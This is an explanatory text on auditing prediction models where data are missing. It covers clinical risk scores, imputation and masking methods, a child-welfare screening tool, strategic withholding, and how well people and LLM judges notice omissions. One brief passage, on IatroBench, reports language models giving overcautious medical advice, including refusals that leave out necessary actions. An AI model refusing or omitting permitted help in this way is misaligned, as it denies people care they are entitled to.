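
An auditor can narrow the possibilities with outside information about the score's accuracy. If specialists reviewed a sample of charts and found the flag wrong for only 2% of patients, different numbers of sepsis cases could explain a gap of at most 2.9 points. For them to explain a gap of 9.6 points, the flag would have to be wrong for at least about 6.3% of patients. This calculation assumes that the flag is equally accurate in both hospitals and for patients with and without sepsis.

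### Tests done for everyone

Some tests involve hardly any decision, such as the blood count that many hospitals take from nearly every patient on admission. When every patient is tested, there is no decision to account for, so separating value from decision is no longer a problem. Shahin and colleagues show that such tests can also settle the question about biology under either of two sets of conditions.

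In the simpler case, the test captures everything about the patient's body that matters for the outcome. It also works the same way in each hospital, and each hospital has patients in every bodily state. The auditor then only has to compare the hospitals' death rates among patients with the same result. In the sepsis example, a perfect test given to everyone would show that 30% of patients in A and 70% in B had sepsis, and that the disease was equally deadly in both.

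Two imperfect tests may be enough to estimate the death rates for patients with and without sepsis. This requires that patients either have sepsis or don't, that everyone gets both tests, that the two hospitals have different shares of sepsis patients, and that each test is equally accurate in both hospitals. Among patients with the same sepsis status, an error on one test must also not change the chance of death or of an error on the other test. The six unknowns are then the share with sepsis in each hospital and two error rates for each test. The combinations of test results provide three independent frequencies per hospital, or six in all, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns and then derive the death rates.

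The records can't confirm these conditions either, but the conditions mostly concern how the tests work, which a laboratory can study directly, rather than how hundreds of doctors decide whom to test. Shahin and colleagues also recommend using deliberate changes in test ordering, such as a new guideline that reaches different wards at different times, because these changes provide information that ordinary records lack.

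On the ward, testing everyone would reveal the lactate of the 700 patients who have no recorded result. But lactate doesn't fully capture how ill a patient is, so a comparison with another hospital could still mistake sicker patients for worse care. A high result also leads to treatment, which changes who dies. Shahin and colleagues' main results rest on the assumption that there is no such effect, so an auditor who applies them to a test that doctors act on would have to add the effect to the analysis.

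## Deciding whether to keep, limit or remove the reliance

The ward's model gives an untested patient a 2% risk of death, which is accurate as long as doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way. The auditor has to advise the hospital on whether the model should keep using the fact that a patient wasn't tested. Removing this signal would make everyday predictions less accurate, but it would avoid a much larger loss of accuracy when doctors change how they choose whom to test.

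### What each side gets right

Gaps can carry information that nothing else in the record contains. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model using the gaps can beat one that has the true value of every missing entry. In the paper's example, two features are coin flips, and the outcome is 1 when both are 1, except that chance sometimes reverses it. The first feature tends to be missing when the outcome is 1. If chance reverses the outcome in 30% of cases, and whether the first feature is missing fails to match the outcome in 10%, a model that knows both features exactly is right 70% of the time. A model that only checks whether the first feature is missing is right 90% of the time.

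This is consistent with Le Morvan and colleagues' proof that a learner can still make the best possible prediction after almost any method of filling in missing values. The proof requires that the learner can tell filled-in values from real ones, which it can't do when the fill is perfect.

On the ward, a model that ignored whether a test was missing would give each of the 700 untested patients a 7.4% risk of death, for a total of 52 expected deaths when only 14 occur. Staff who trusted it would give a lot of attention to patients who are doing fine.

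One argument against keeping the reliance is that gaps reflect habits, access to care and broken software, all of which can change and none of which the people who run the model may control. In Groenwold's simulation, the model with a mask overestimated risk by about 10 percentage points once everyone was measured. Even if nothing changes, a model that lowers a patient's estimated risk because no doctor was worried just repeats the doctors' own opinion. A second opinion might have mattered for the 14 untested patients who died, but the model rates them as safe.

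Both arguments are correct about the ward, so a general rule for or against using gaps won't help much, and the auditor has to decide for each column separately.

### Four questions about a column

Auditors can use past records to judge how stable the process that leaves the gaps is. If doctors tested about 30% of patients through several changes of staff and guidelines, and untested patients kept dying at about 2%, the testing habit is probably robust. However, a planned change, such as a cheaper test, counts for more than past stability.

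Whether to keep, limit or remove the reliance depends partly on who controls the process that leaves data missing. A hospital that orders its own tests can warn the model's team before it changes a protocol, while a company that buys records from 50 clinics will find out about a change afterwards. If the people being scored control which data are missing, they may use that control to get a better score.

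The decision depends partly on whom an error would harm and how badly. During a laboratory outage, the ward's model predicts 20 deaths where 74 occur, and such false reassurance can kill patients. If the hospital uses the score only to decide whom the pharmacist visits first, the same error matters much less.

The decision depends partly on whether staff can measure the value for everyone. This is more practical for a cheap lactate test than for an expensive brain scan. Collecting some information, such as a family's private medical history, would be intrusive regardless of cost.

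### Keeping the gaps in plain view

If the answers are favourable, the hospital can keep the mask as a separate column and monitor how often values are missing and what happens to the patients who lack them. The mask can improve predictions substantially. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) reports predictions of short-term survival for 36,296 intensive-care patients from 67 laboratory tests. Adding the mask to a logistic regression with multiple imputation raised its AUC from 0.736 to 0.785.

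The hospital also needs a fallback model, which the team has to fit and test in advance. Setting the mask column to zero in the existing model would give the wrong risk. In the linear ward model, an untested patient's risk is 0.20 − 0.18 = 2%. With the mask at zero, it becomes 20%, the death rate among tested patients, but the right figure in an outage is 7.4%.

McTavish and colleagues' own method, M-GAM, makes the effect of each gap easier to read. It is an additive model, meaning that each feature contributes its own amount to a total score:

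score = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼ βⱼmⱼ + Σⱼₖ mⱼaⱼₖ(xₖ)

Here fⱼ is the usual contribution of feature j, which is zero when the value is missing, and mⱼ is its entry in the mask. The weight βⱼ is a fixed adjustment for a missing value. The last term changes the contribution of another feature, k, when feature j is missing.

If the score is the log-odds of death, the ward's model starts at −3.00 for a normal lactate, adds 3.22 if the lactate is high and subtracts 0.90 if it is missing. A clinician can see the −0.90 and object to it. The last term lets a missing value affect the score differently in different patients, as it can in a boosted tree.

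With 30 features, there are 930 possible contributions of these kinds, even before the model divides each feature into ranges. M-GAM therefore penalizes every nonzero weight. With fewer than 40 weights, it matched the accuracy of additive models built on ten imputed copies of the data. One of the test datasets, on credit risk, had separate codes for three reasons a value was missing, and M-GAM can give each reason its own weight.

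The method was more accurate than imputation mainly in tests where McTavish and colleagues had deleted values according to the outcome. On naturally occurring gaps, it was about as accurate as the alternatives, so its main benefit is that people can read it. They also warn that gaps are especially vulnerable to changes in practice. A visible weight helps a team find the problem, but someone still has to notice that the weight is out of date.

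### Training a model to do without missing values

Another approach is to penalise a model for needing values that records often lack. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, train models to minimise

average prediction error + α × ρ

where ρ is the share of patients for whom the model has to look up at least one missing value. A larger α makes the model avoid such values more strongly.

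Their example is a decision tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment. The ordinary tree starts with the size of the hippocampus on an MRI scan, which 77% of patients never had. The penalised tree starts with a short cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients who score badly, all of whom have one. The penalty lowers ρ from 0.77 to zero and AUC from 0.74 to 0.73.

The table compares ordinary boosted trees (XGBoost) with the penalised kind on four datasets.

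| Prediction | AUC, ordinary | ρ, ordinary | AUC, penalised | ρ, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of diagnosis in suspected dementia | 0.790 | 60.9% | 0.785 | 1.6% |
| Credit risk | 0.784 | 69.3% | 0.756 | 5.9% |
| Life expectancy above the median | 0.982 | 56.1% | 0.959 | 16.5% |
| High blood pressure | 0.848 | 95.7% | 0.832 | 0.3% |

Stempfle and colleagues deliberately accepted some loss of accuracy. They chose the setting with the lowest ρ among those that reached at least 95% of the best AUC in cross-validation.

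The method works well when recorded columns explain who gets measured. Suppose the ward had a column for clinicians' concern, and doctors tested exactly the patients who worried them. A tree could split on concern first and use lactate only for the patients who raised it. It would reproduce all three death rates with a ρ of zero. Without that column, any use of lactate requires a value that 70% of patients lack, so a heavily penalised model would give everyone a 7.4% risk, and its log-loss would rise from 0.171 to 0.264. When gaps are independent and completely random, a model can avoid them only by using lactate for fewer patients. If it uses lactate for half of all patients, the value will be missing for at least 35% of the whole ward.

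A model with a ρ of zero can still depend on doctors' habits. The penalised dementia tree works because clinics scan the patients who score badly. If clinics stop doing so, the tree will need scans that don't exist. Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave robustness to such changes for later work.

Clinicians may be receptive to models of this general kind. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Prediction with Missing Values at Test Time* (Stempfle, 2025) describes a survey in which they favoured models that handle missing values without a separate filling step. But boosted trees with default branches also do this, and their reliance on missingness is hard to see.

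### Hiding values at random, or measuring everyone

A team can also weaken the signal by deleting recorded values at random during training, so that some blanks come from a lottery and not from a doctor's judgement. If the team hides a fraction h of the ward's 300 results, the model's risk for a blank becomes

(14 + 60h) / (700 + 300h)

Hiding half the results gives the 5.2% predicted risk for untested patients calculated earlier, and hiding 90% gives 7.0%. At 5.2%, the model would predict 52 deaths in an outage instead of 20, which is closer to the true 74. But without an outage, it would predict 36 deaths among the untested patients, of whom 14 die. It would also still assign a 4.8% risk to patients with a normal result, so it would make the same error as before if the ward began testing everyone.

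Randomly hiding values during training is more useful for columns that are almost never empty, such as heart rate, because a boosted tree otherwise has few missing values from which to learn default branches.

The team can avoid the compromise by using a separate code for each reason a value is missing. It could copy all 1,000 records, delete lactate from the copies and mark the deleted values "laboratory closed", while the original 700 blanks keep the code "not ordered". The model would then learn a risk of 7.4% for "laboratory closed" and 2.0% for "not ordered". This works only if the live software can distinguish a closed laboratory from a test that wasn't ordered.

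Measuring lactate for everyone removes the gap but requires 700 more tests. The ward would do 50 tests to find each patient with high lactate if there are 14 among those 700, and between three and four if there are 210. The random sample of 50 suggested earlier would show which number is closer. The hospital also has to retrain the model on outcomes collected under the new policy, because the old model would overpredict deaths.

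When an image model responds to a missing object, the team has no mask to edit, so it has to use training penalties like those in the skin-lesion experiment.

### A child-welfare tool built on public records

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The tool uses administrative data to estimate the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a version that showed staff a score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The inputs included earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, the courts and behavioural-health services.

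In an open letter, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2018), the tool's best-known critic, argues that it has data only on families who use public services, so poor and working-class families get higher scores and more scrutiny. A parent who gets drug treatment through a public programme leaves an entry, while one who pays a private clinic has the same record as a parent with no drug problem. Eubanks also quotes a county official who conceded, "We definitely oversample the poor." Youth Today's *Pittsburgh misuses big data to target poor children for foster care* (2018) reports that, by Eubanks's count, a quarter of the variables measure poverty directly and another quarter measure contact with child welfare and juvenile justice.

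The county replied that receiving public benefits lowers the score for nearly half of families, and that poverty doesn't excuse the county from making better decisions about children (Center for Health Journalism, *Can big data help prevent child abuse and neglect?*, 2019). Eubanks answered that benefits must then raise the score for the other 55%. Neither figure settles the dispute, because counting how many scores rise or fall doesn't show how much they change. The comparison that matters is between two families with the same problem, one treated publicly and one privately, and the county has no data on private treatment.

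Its stronger argument concerns what the tool replaced. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' project web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff had been dismissing 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Two ethicists who reviewed the planned design thought that not using the tool would raise ethical problems, given its greater accuracy. The department agreed in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017).

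But accuracy here means predicting removals, and a removal normally follows a report and an investigation. Families in contact with public agencies meet more professionals who have a duty to report suspected abuse. A family that deals only with private providers may have fewer chances of being reported and having a child removed, as well as fewer records for the model to use as inputs. A model can therefore be accurate on the county's records and still underestimate the danger to that family's children.

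De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a scoring tool with a software fault that made some database queries return zero for information that existed, so staff saw wrong scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. They could still hear the call and look up the family's history, and they evidently used both. Overall, staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived. The rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children. Among the highest-risk cases, it did not seem to depend on neighbourhood poverty.

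This is good evidence that people can correct a false zero when they can find the right entry with one search. It doesn't answer Eubanks's objection, because the researchers' corrected scores came from the same public records. If a family used private doctors, that history would be missing from the displayed score, the corrected score and the screen where staff would look for it.

Later findings are mixed. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites research which found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. In an Associated Press investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, county officials called such research "hypothetical" because workers can always override the tool. The researchers disputed parts of the agency's account of their work. An analysis published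 by the ACLU of Florida found that the tool could rate households with a disabled member as higher risk, and that other designs might discriminate less with about the same accuracy. The ACLU is an advocacy organisation, but if it is right, the accuracy argument doesn't justify this particular design.

Measuring the missing values for everyone would mean collecting private medical records from families, which few people would accept. The county can more easily change what a score leads to. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the screening tool with Hello Baby, a model the county uses to find families with newborns who might benefit most from support. A wrong score from Hello Baby leads to an unnecessary offer of help, or to no offer, so moderate accuracy is good enough. A wrong score from the screening tool can lead to an investigation of the family. The case for relying on who appears in public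 records is therefore much weaker for the screening tool than for Hello Baby.

### How the choice of fill shifts errors between groups

Even a routine decision about imputation can change which group a model fails, while barely changing its AUC. In Jeanselme and colleagues' intensive-care data, filling gaps with the average of all patients gave an AUC of 0.745, and filling them with the average of the patient's own ethnic group gave 0.744. If the hospital gave priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, the model using the overall average would miss a smaller share of high-risk Black patients than of other high-risk patients, while the model using group averages would miss a larger share.

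Filling in a missing value with the group's average can be less accurate than using the whole population's average, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose doctors weigh people in one group mainly when they look overweight. The group's recorded average is 90 kg, the population average is 80 kg, and the actual average of the group's unweighed members is 78 kg. For those members, the group average is 12 kg too high, while the population average is only 2 kg too high. Auditors can't detect this from the records, because nobody weighed those people.

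Adding the mask didn't solve the problem either. In the same data, it gave the smallest gap in AUC between Black patients and others, but the largest between publicly and privately insured patients. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend trying several ways of handling missing values and reporting how the errors in each group change. If the pattern of missing data will stay the same when the model is in use, the comparison can guide the choice of model. If data collection is about to improve, the spread of results across methods shows how uncertain any claim of fairness is.

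### People who choose what to leave out

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody withholds information to influence the model, but applicants for loans, jobs and college places have good reason to. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why withheld information should count as bad news when people have such a reason.

Suppose ten applicants each have a different test score from 1 to 10, which they can prove at no cost and can't forge. If a college assumes that an applicant who doesn't send a score is average, at 5.5, everyone with a 6 or more will send theirs. The remaining applicants average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 send theirs too. The average drops to 2, so the applicant with a 3 sends theirs, then the one with a 2, and only the applicant with a 1 stays silent.

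The chain stops early if some people have no score to disclose. If the pool also includes ten applicants who never took the test and would have averaged 5.5, those with scores from 1 to 4 can withhold them and pass as non-takers. The group without scores then averages 4.6, so judging everyone in it by that average underrates the non-takers by almost a point and overrates the weakest test-takers. The reasoning also fails when proof is expensive, or when the college doesn't know that a test exists.

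Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, design classifiers for data in which some values are missing innocently and others are withheld deliberately. They call a classifier truthful if hiding a feature can never improve an applicant's result. One method is a logistic regression that codes every feature so that larger values can only help the applicant, and treats a missing value as zero. Another trains several classifiers, each requiring a particular set of features, and accepts an applicant if at least one of them does.

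The tests of these methods used credit data from four countries, with 20% of the values deleted at random to imitate unintentional gaps. Half the applicants were creditworthy, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares the truthful regression with an ordinary one that fills gaps with the average or most common value.

| Data | Ordinary, honest applicants | Ordinary, strategic applicants | Truthful, either kind |
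|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

The protection lowers accuracy by 0.4 to 3 points, but a model without it can become useless. This comparison assumes that applicants know how the classifier works and that the training data was reported honestly.

Limiting the reliance can reduce accuracy far more when most results are missing for innocent reasons. If a life insurer used the ward's model and let applicants decide which results to send, someone with high lactate could cut their predicted risk from 55.6% to 2.0% by leaving that result out. To prevent this, the model must never give a blank a lower risk than a high result. The insurer's best option is then to give both groups a risk of 8.1%, which is four times too high for untested people and far too low for those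 with high lactate. Krishnaswamy and colleagues accept that their methods may hurt people who have less data through no fault of their own, such as immigrants without a credit history.

### Matching the remedy to the case

When several rows of this table apply, the one with the most serious possible error should probably decide.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stable practice under the hospital's control, and errors that staff can catch | Keep the mask, monitor it and prepare a fallback model | Continual checking |
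| Staff need to question individual predictions | Additive model with visible gap terms | Still fails when practice changes |
| Recorded columns explain who gets measured | Missingness-avoiding model | Usually a small loss of accuracy |
| A column could suddenly stop arriving | Hide values in training, with a separate code for the fault | Worse predictions now if the codes can't be kept apart |
| The measurement is cheap, safe and acceptable | Measure everyone and retrain | Extra tests and a wait for new outcomes |
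| Gaps follow income or access, and errors lead to coercion | Remove the column and its stand-ins, or use the score only to offer help | Lower accuracy on the recorded outcome |
| The people being scored choose what to reveal | Truthful classifier | Penalises people who have nothing to show |

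## Asking people and language models to find what was left out

Much of an audit is reading documents that others wrote, such as incident reports, interview notes, dataset descriptions, or the answer key a team used to score its model. A reviewer can catch an error in these by checking sentences against the facts. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the reviewer has to think of the missing item before looking for it, which takes most of the effort.

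### People and the feature-positive effect

Animals and people learn more easily from something present than from something absent. Around 1970, the psychologists Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury showed pigeons two displays that were identical except for an extra mark on one. When pecking the marked display earned food, the birds learned to peck it and leave the other alone. When only the unmarked display earned food, most kept pecking both, although the mark was just as informative. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect. In 1980, Joseph Newman, William Wolff and Eliot Hearst found it in adults who had to work out which patterns of symbols counted as correct. People usually found the rule if it depended on the presence of a symbol, but often missed it if it depended on its absence.

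Reviewing a document differs from discovering a rule by trial and error, and the evidence on how well people spot omissions when reviewing is mixed. *For the record*, a review of research on software that turns speech into medical and dental records, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot because clinicians have to notice that something is absent. But in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught planted omissions about as often as planted objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* and note that the physicians did not have the source document. Perhaps they did as well on omissions because their training had given them a mental list of what such a message should contain. They still missed most errors of both kinds,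 so a physician's read-through is a weak safeguard.

### Finding deleted lines

In June 2025, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) published *AbsenceBench*, a test of whether language models notice omissions. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy from which they had deleted about a tenth of the lines, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. The score, F1, combines recall (the share of the deleted lines that the model listed) with precision (the share of the listed lines that really were missing):

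F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers, 87.3% on poems and only 30.9% on software changes. Models did much better at spotting additions. When the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and software changes, all three models they tried scored at least 86.2%.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism, since a deleted line leaves no words to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap, and the scores of three models rose by an average of 41.9% in relative terms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 66.9% to 83.3%. This fits the explanation, but it's weaker evidence than it seems because the markers also showed how many lines were missing and where.

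Later results are much better. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing such tests, includes a new run in which Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On software changes it scored 23.4% with one prompt and 44.7% with another. It found 93% of the deleted lines with the first prompt and nearly all of them with the second, but lost points by also listing lines that weren't missing. With the first prompt it listed 26 lines per document, when on average fewer than four were missing.

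The better prompt's score across all documents rose from 71% to 96% after the researchers split the work into batches and checked that each batch came back complete.

Claude 4 Sonnet is a 2025 model, and the strongest models of late 2026 can write and run programs as they work. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can solve their task. An auditor who has both versions of a document is therefore better off using a file-comparison tool, or having a model run one. But auditors usually have only the version with the gap.

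### Judging clinical notes

Fox and colleagues studied this harder case with AI scribes, which draft a medical note from a recorded consultation. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. To check notes in bulk, companies use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note to look for problems. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and they have released their test set and prompts.

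They needed notes with one known omission each, but clinicians' own notes were a poor standard because all 98 that they examined differed materially from the transcript. So they had models extract the facts from each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and built 500 pairs, each with a repaired note and a copy with one change. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 passed inspection. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

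The eight judge designs were all the combinations of three choices: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was asked once or eight times. The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the intact version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50. The last two columns show the results when the judge saw one note at a time, as it would in practice.

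| Judge design | Discrimination, added or altered | Discrimination, omitted | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support, yes/no, eight times | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
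| Support, score, once | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges were good at spotting added or altered content, but they detected omissions at a rate close to chance. Telling them to check for completeness mostly made them flag all notes more often, including complete ones.

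Rewording the prompt helped little. One judge the company uses in production had an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction lowered the share of omissions it caught from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of complete notes. The researchers also tried software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the higher-scoring versions. For the best of the eight designs, the prompt it selected improved discrimination by 0.004 on new consultations, far less than the variation between runs.

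These figures come from one family of models, which had to answer without first reasoning at length. Two of the designs showed the same imbalance with a Gemini model, but one of them caught about 20% of omissions while flagging only 2% of complete notes. Letting the original judge reason raised its discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 in one design, but its discrimination on added and altered content also improved, so the gap remained. An auditor should expect the imbalance but measure its size on the model in use.

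### Turning one open question into many closed ones

Fox and colleagues had more success when they asked the judge about specific facts instead of asking whether anything was missing. A model first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removed doubtful or repeated facts and graded the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. The judge then did a presence check, answering a closed question about whether each fact was in the note. This gave the judge something definite to look for. The system flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones.

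A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check each one did better on detection, catching 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. The prompt-rewriting software had produced this prompt earlier, but the prompt worked well only once the model had room to reason. It cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the method that runs the steps separately. However, the single prompt returns only a score, while the separate-step method names the missing fact, which a clinician can check in seconds.

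Having the list accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers put the list in the judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It was 0.79 with a simpler version of the method that skips the grading but still gives a separate verdict on each fact. Averaging the verdicts loses much of this gain, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the facts on their lists, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission. On held-out data, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of omissions, while an averaged score with the same rate of false alarms caught 7.6%.

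Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, found that people can also miss omissions when they make an overall judgement. The study scored medical advice from language models for harm caused by omissions. One evaluation checked each response against six to eight necessary actions that a physician had listed in advance for that case. Of the 551 responses in which it found such harm, a judge using a general rubric gave 477 a score of zero. Two physicians who applied the same rubric agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras attributes the missed omissions to the rubric. Under that rubric, a refusal that points to usable help elsewhere can score at most 1 on a scale of 4. A language model also carried out the itemised evaluation, and the cases were ones likely to make models overcautious, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary medical questions.

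Even the better methods miss most omissions, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a note is complete. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At the rates above, the rule about critical facts flags 49 of them and wrongly flags 22 of the other 800. Of the 929 notes without a flag, 151 are incomplete, or 16%, compared with 20% of all the notes. With the single prompt, 14% of the notes without a flag are incomplete.

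The method also misses particular kinds of error. In 57 pairs, the researchers removed a fact's main statement but left another full mention elsewhere in the note. The rule caught none of these and the single prompt caught four. Although these notes still contained the fact, the surviving mention was usually under a different heading, so a clinician who looks only under the expected one would not find it. A list of expected facts is also little use for detecting invented ones, since adding a false statement doesn't remove a true one. Discrimination on added or altered content was only 0.66 for the averaged verdicts, well below any of the eight simple judges, so a reviewer has to check accuracy separately.

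Real notes were even harder. The researchers tried both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission that a panel of models had verified. The rule flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes, but also 22.4% of the notes in which the panel had found nothing. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with verified omissions and 44.2% of the others. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed. With a stricter threshold chosen on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions and 5.2% of the others. Anyone who sets a threshold on artificial gaps therefore has to set it again on real documents.

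### Answer keys written by models

Teams increasingly let language models write the answer keys and software tests used to check another model's output. If a key omits a right answer, the model under test loses points for giving it. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models write these keys and tests when they answer without reasoning first.

In one experiment, models were given 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing. With numbers and rules such as "is prime", it judged perfectly but scored only 0.79 when listing, because it left out correct answers that it could recognise individually.

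Models were also poor at repairing such lists. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, reviewing models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Some of those catches came from a general tendency to object, so the rate of objections to flawless keys has to be subtracted. After that correction, the detection rate was 0.30 for extra answers and 0.09 for missing ones, and the second rate was not clearly different from zero. A review process that mainly removes wrong entries will therefore leave a key with a larger share of omissions among its remaining errors. In a collection of 43,227 scored items from actual use, missing answers in the keys outnumbered extra ones by ten to one, though a language model judged what counted as an error.

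Asking for the rule instead of the list nearly eliminated the problem. The same models could write a short program that tested whether a word fit, and the sets these programs produced had an F1 of about 0.99. The program goes through every word, so the model no longer has to keep track of which words it has covered or decide when to stop.

But the prompt had already stated the rule, and the model only had to translate it into code. Writing tests for software from a prose description is harder, because the model has to work out what the software should do in each case. Tests by four models of different sizes accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, often because the model had miscalculated the expected result. A simple safeguard was to run each set of tests on a program known to be correct and discard the set if it rejected that program. The remaining tests wrongly rejected at most about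 5% of correct programs, but most sets had been discarded.

Reasoning helps when a short rule exists. Letting GPT-5.1 reason first reduced its gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01, but did not make it better at writing software tests. A program is still the better choice for an auditor whenever a rule defines the list, because anyone can read the rule and run it again.

### Reviewing an incident report

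The same methods work on documents that people write. Suppose an auditor receives this report from the ward:

> At 14:10 on 3 March, a software update cut the link between the laboratory and the ward's risk model. The model received no new lactate results and underestimated some patients' risk. Engineers restored the link at 09:30 the next day. Staff reviewed the affected patients, listed in the appendix, and found no harm. The team now tests the link after every update.

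Before opening the report, the auditor lists what such a report should contain, because the report's own structure would otherwise shape the list. The auditor then grades each item by checking whether the report includes it, and answers "yes" only after finding the words that show it does. Someone asked only whether anything was missing might reasonably say no, because the report reads well.

| Expected item | Importance | Source of the item | In the report? |
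|---|---|---|---|
| When the fault began and ended | Critical | Hospital's template | Yes: "14:10 on 3 March", "09:30 the next day" |
| What caused it | Critical | Hospital's template | Yes: "a software update cut the link" |
| Every patient whose lactate result did not reach the model | Critical | Query of laboratory and model records | Partly: 9 of 12 |
| Which of those patients had high lactate | Critical | Ward doctors | No |
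| Whether a wrong score changed anyone's care | Critical | Ward doctors | No |
| How staff discovered the fault | Supporting | Hospital's template | No |
| Why existing checks missed it | Supporting | Earlier incident reports | No |
| What will prevent a repeat | Supporting | Hospital's template | Yes: "tests the link after every update" |

The requirement to quote the report matters most for the question about care. "Found no harm" doesn't answer that question, because a doctor could have delayed a treatment over a low score without lasting harm to the patient.

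The auditor builds the list of patients from a rule rather than asking a person or a language model to recall it. The list includes every patient for whom the laboratory issued a lactate result during the fault but the model's record has none. A query finds 12 such patients, while the appendix lists nine, and a file comparison identifies the other three. If one of those three had high lactate, the model gave a 2.0% risk of death when it should have given 55.6%, and nobody reviewed that patient for harm. In that case, the sentence about harm is no longer good evidence, even though it contains no lie.

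For each "no", the auditor asks the author the specific question. Like a blank in a patient's record, a missing item may mean that nobody looked into the matter, that somebody did but didn't write it down, or that the author chose to leave it out. The auditor lists the missing items by name instead of reporting a score, because the ward can't tell from "three and a half out of eight" what to fix. Someone also has to check the report's statements against the system's logs, since a complete report can still be wrong.

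The auditor should test the reviewers as well. The auditor can take old reports that specialists consider complete, delete one critical item from some of them, and measure what share of the deletions the reviewers catch and what share of the intact reports they flag. The auditor can use these two rates to judge how much to trust a verdict of "nothing missing". The results on commercial scribe notes suggest that the rates may be different for real omissions.

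### Where the list comes from and what it cannot cover

In the example, the expected items came from a template, a query, the ward's doctors and earlier reports, all of which have gaps. A template includes only what its writers foresaw. A transcript contains only what people said, so if a doctor never asked about allergies, neither the note nor a list built from the transcript will mention them. Earlier incident reports may have the same omission as a new one, so comparing them would make the gap look normal.

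A longer list isn't always better, because a good document leaves minor things out. When Fox and colleagues changed their rule to also flag missing facts of supporting importance, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete ones. It therefore matters how each fact's importance is graded, and this is hard to get right. Two models that graded importance without written criteria agreed barely more often than chance. With written criteria, two graders agreed much better. But a physician among the authors, who graded ten of the facts that had triggered a flag without seeing the system's grades, rated only one as critical, though all ten seemed clinically relevant. People who know the work should therefore decide which items are critical before the review begins.

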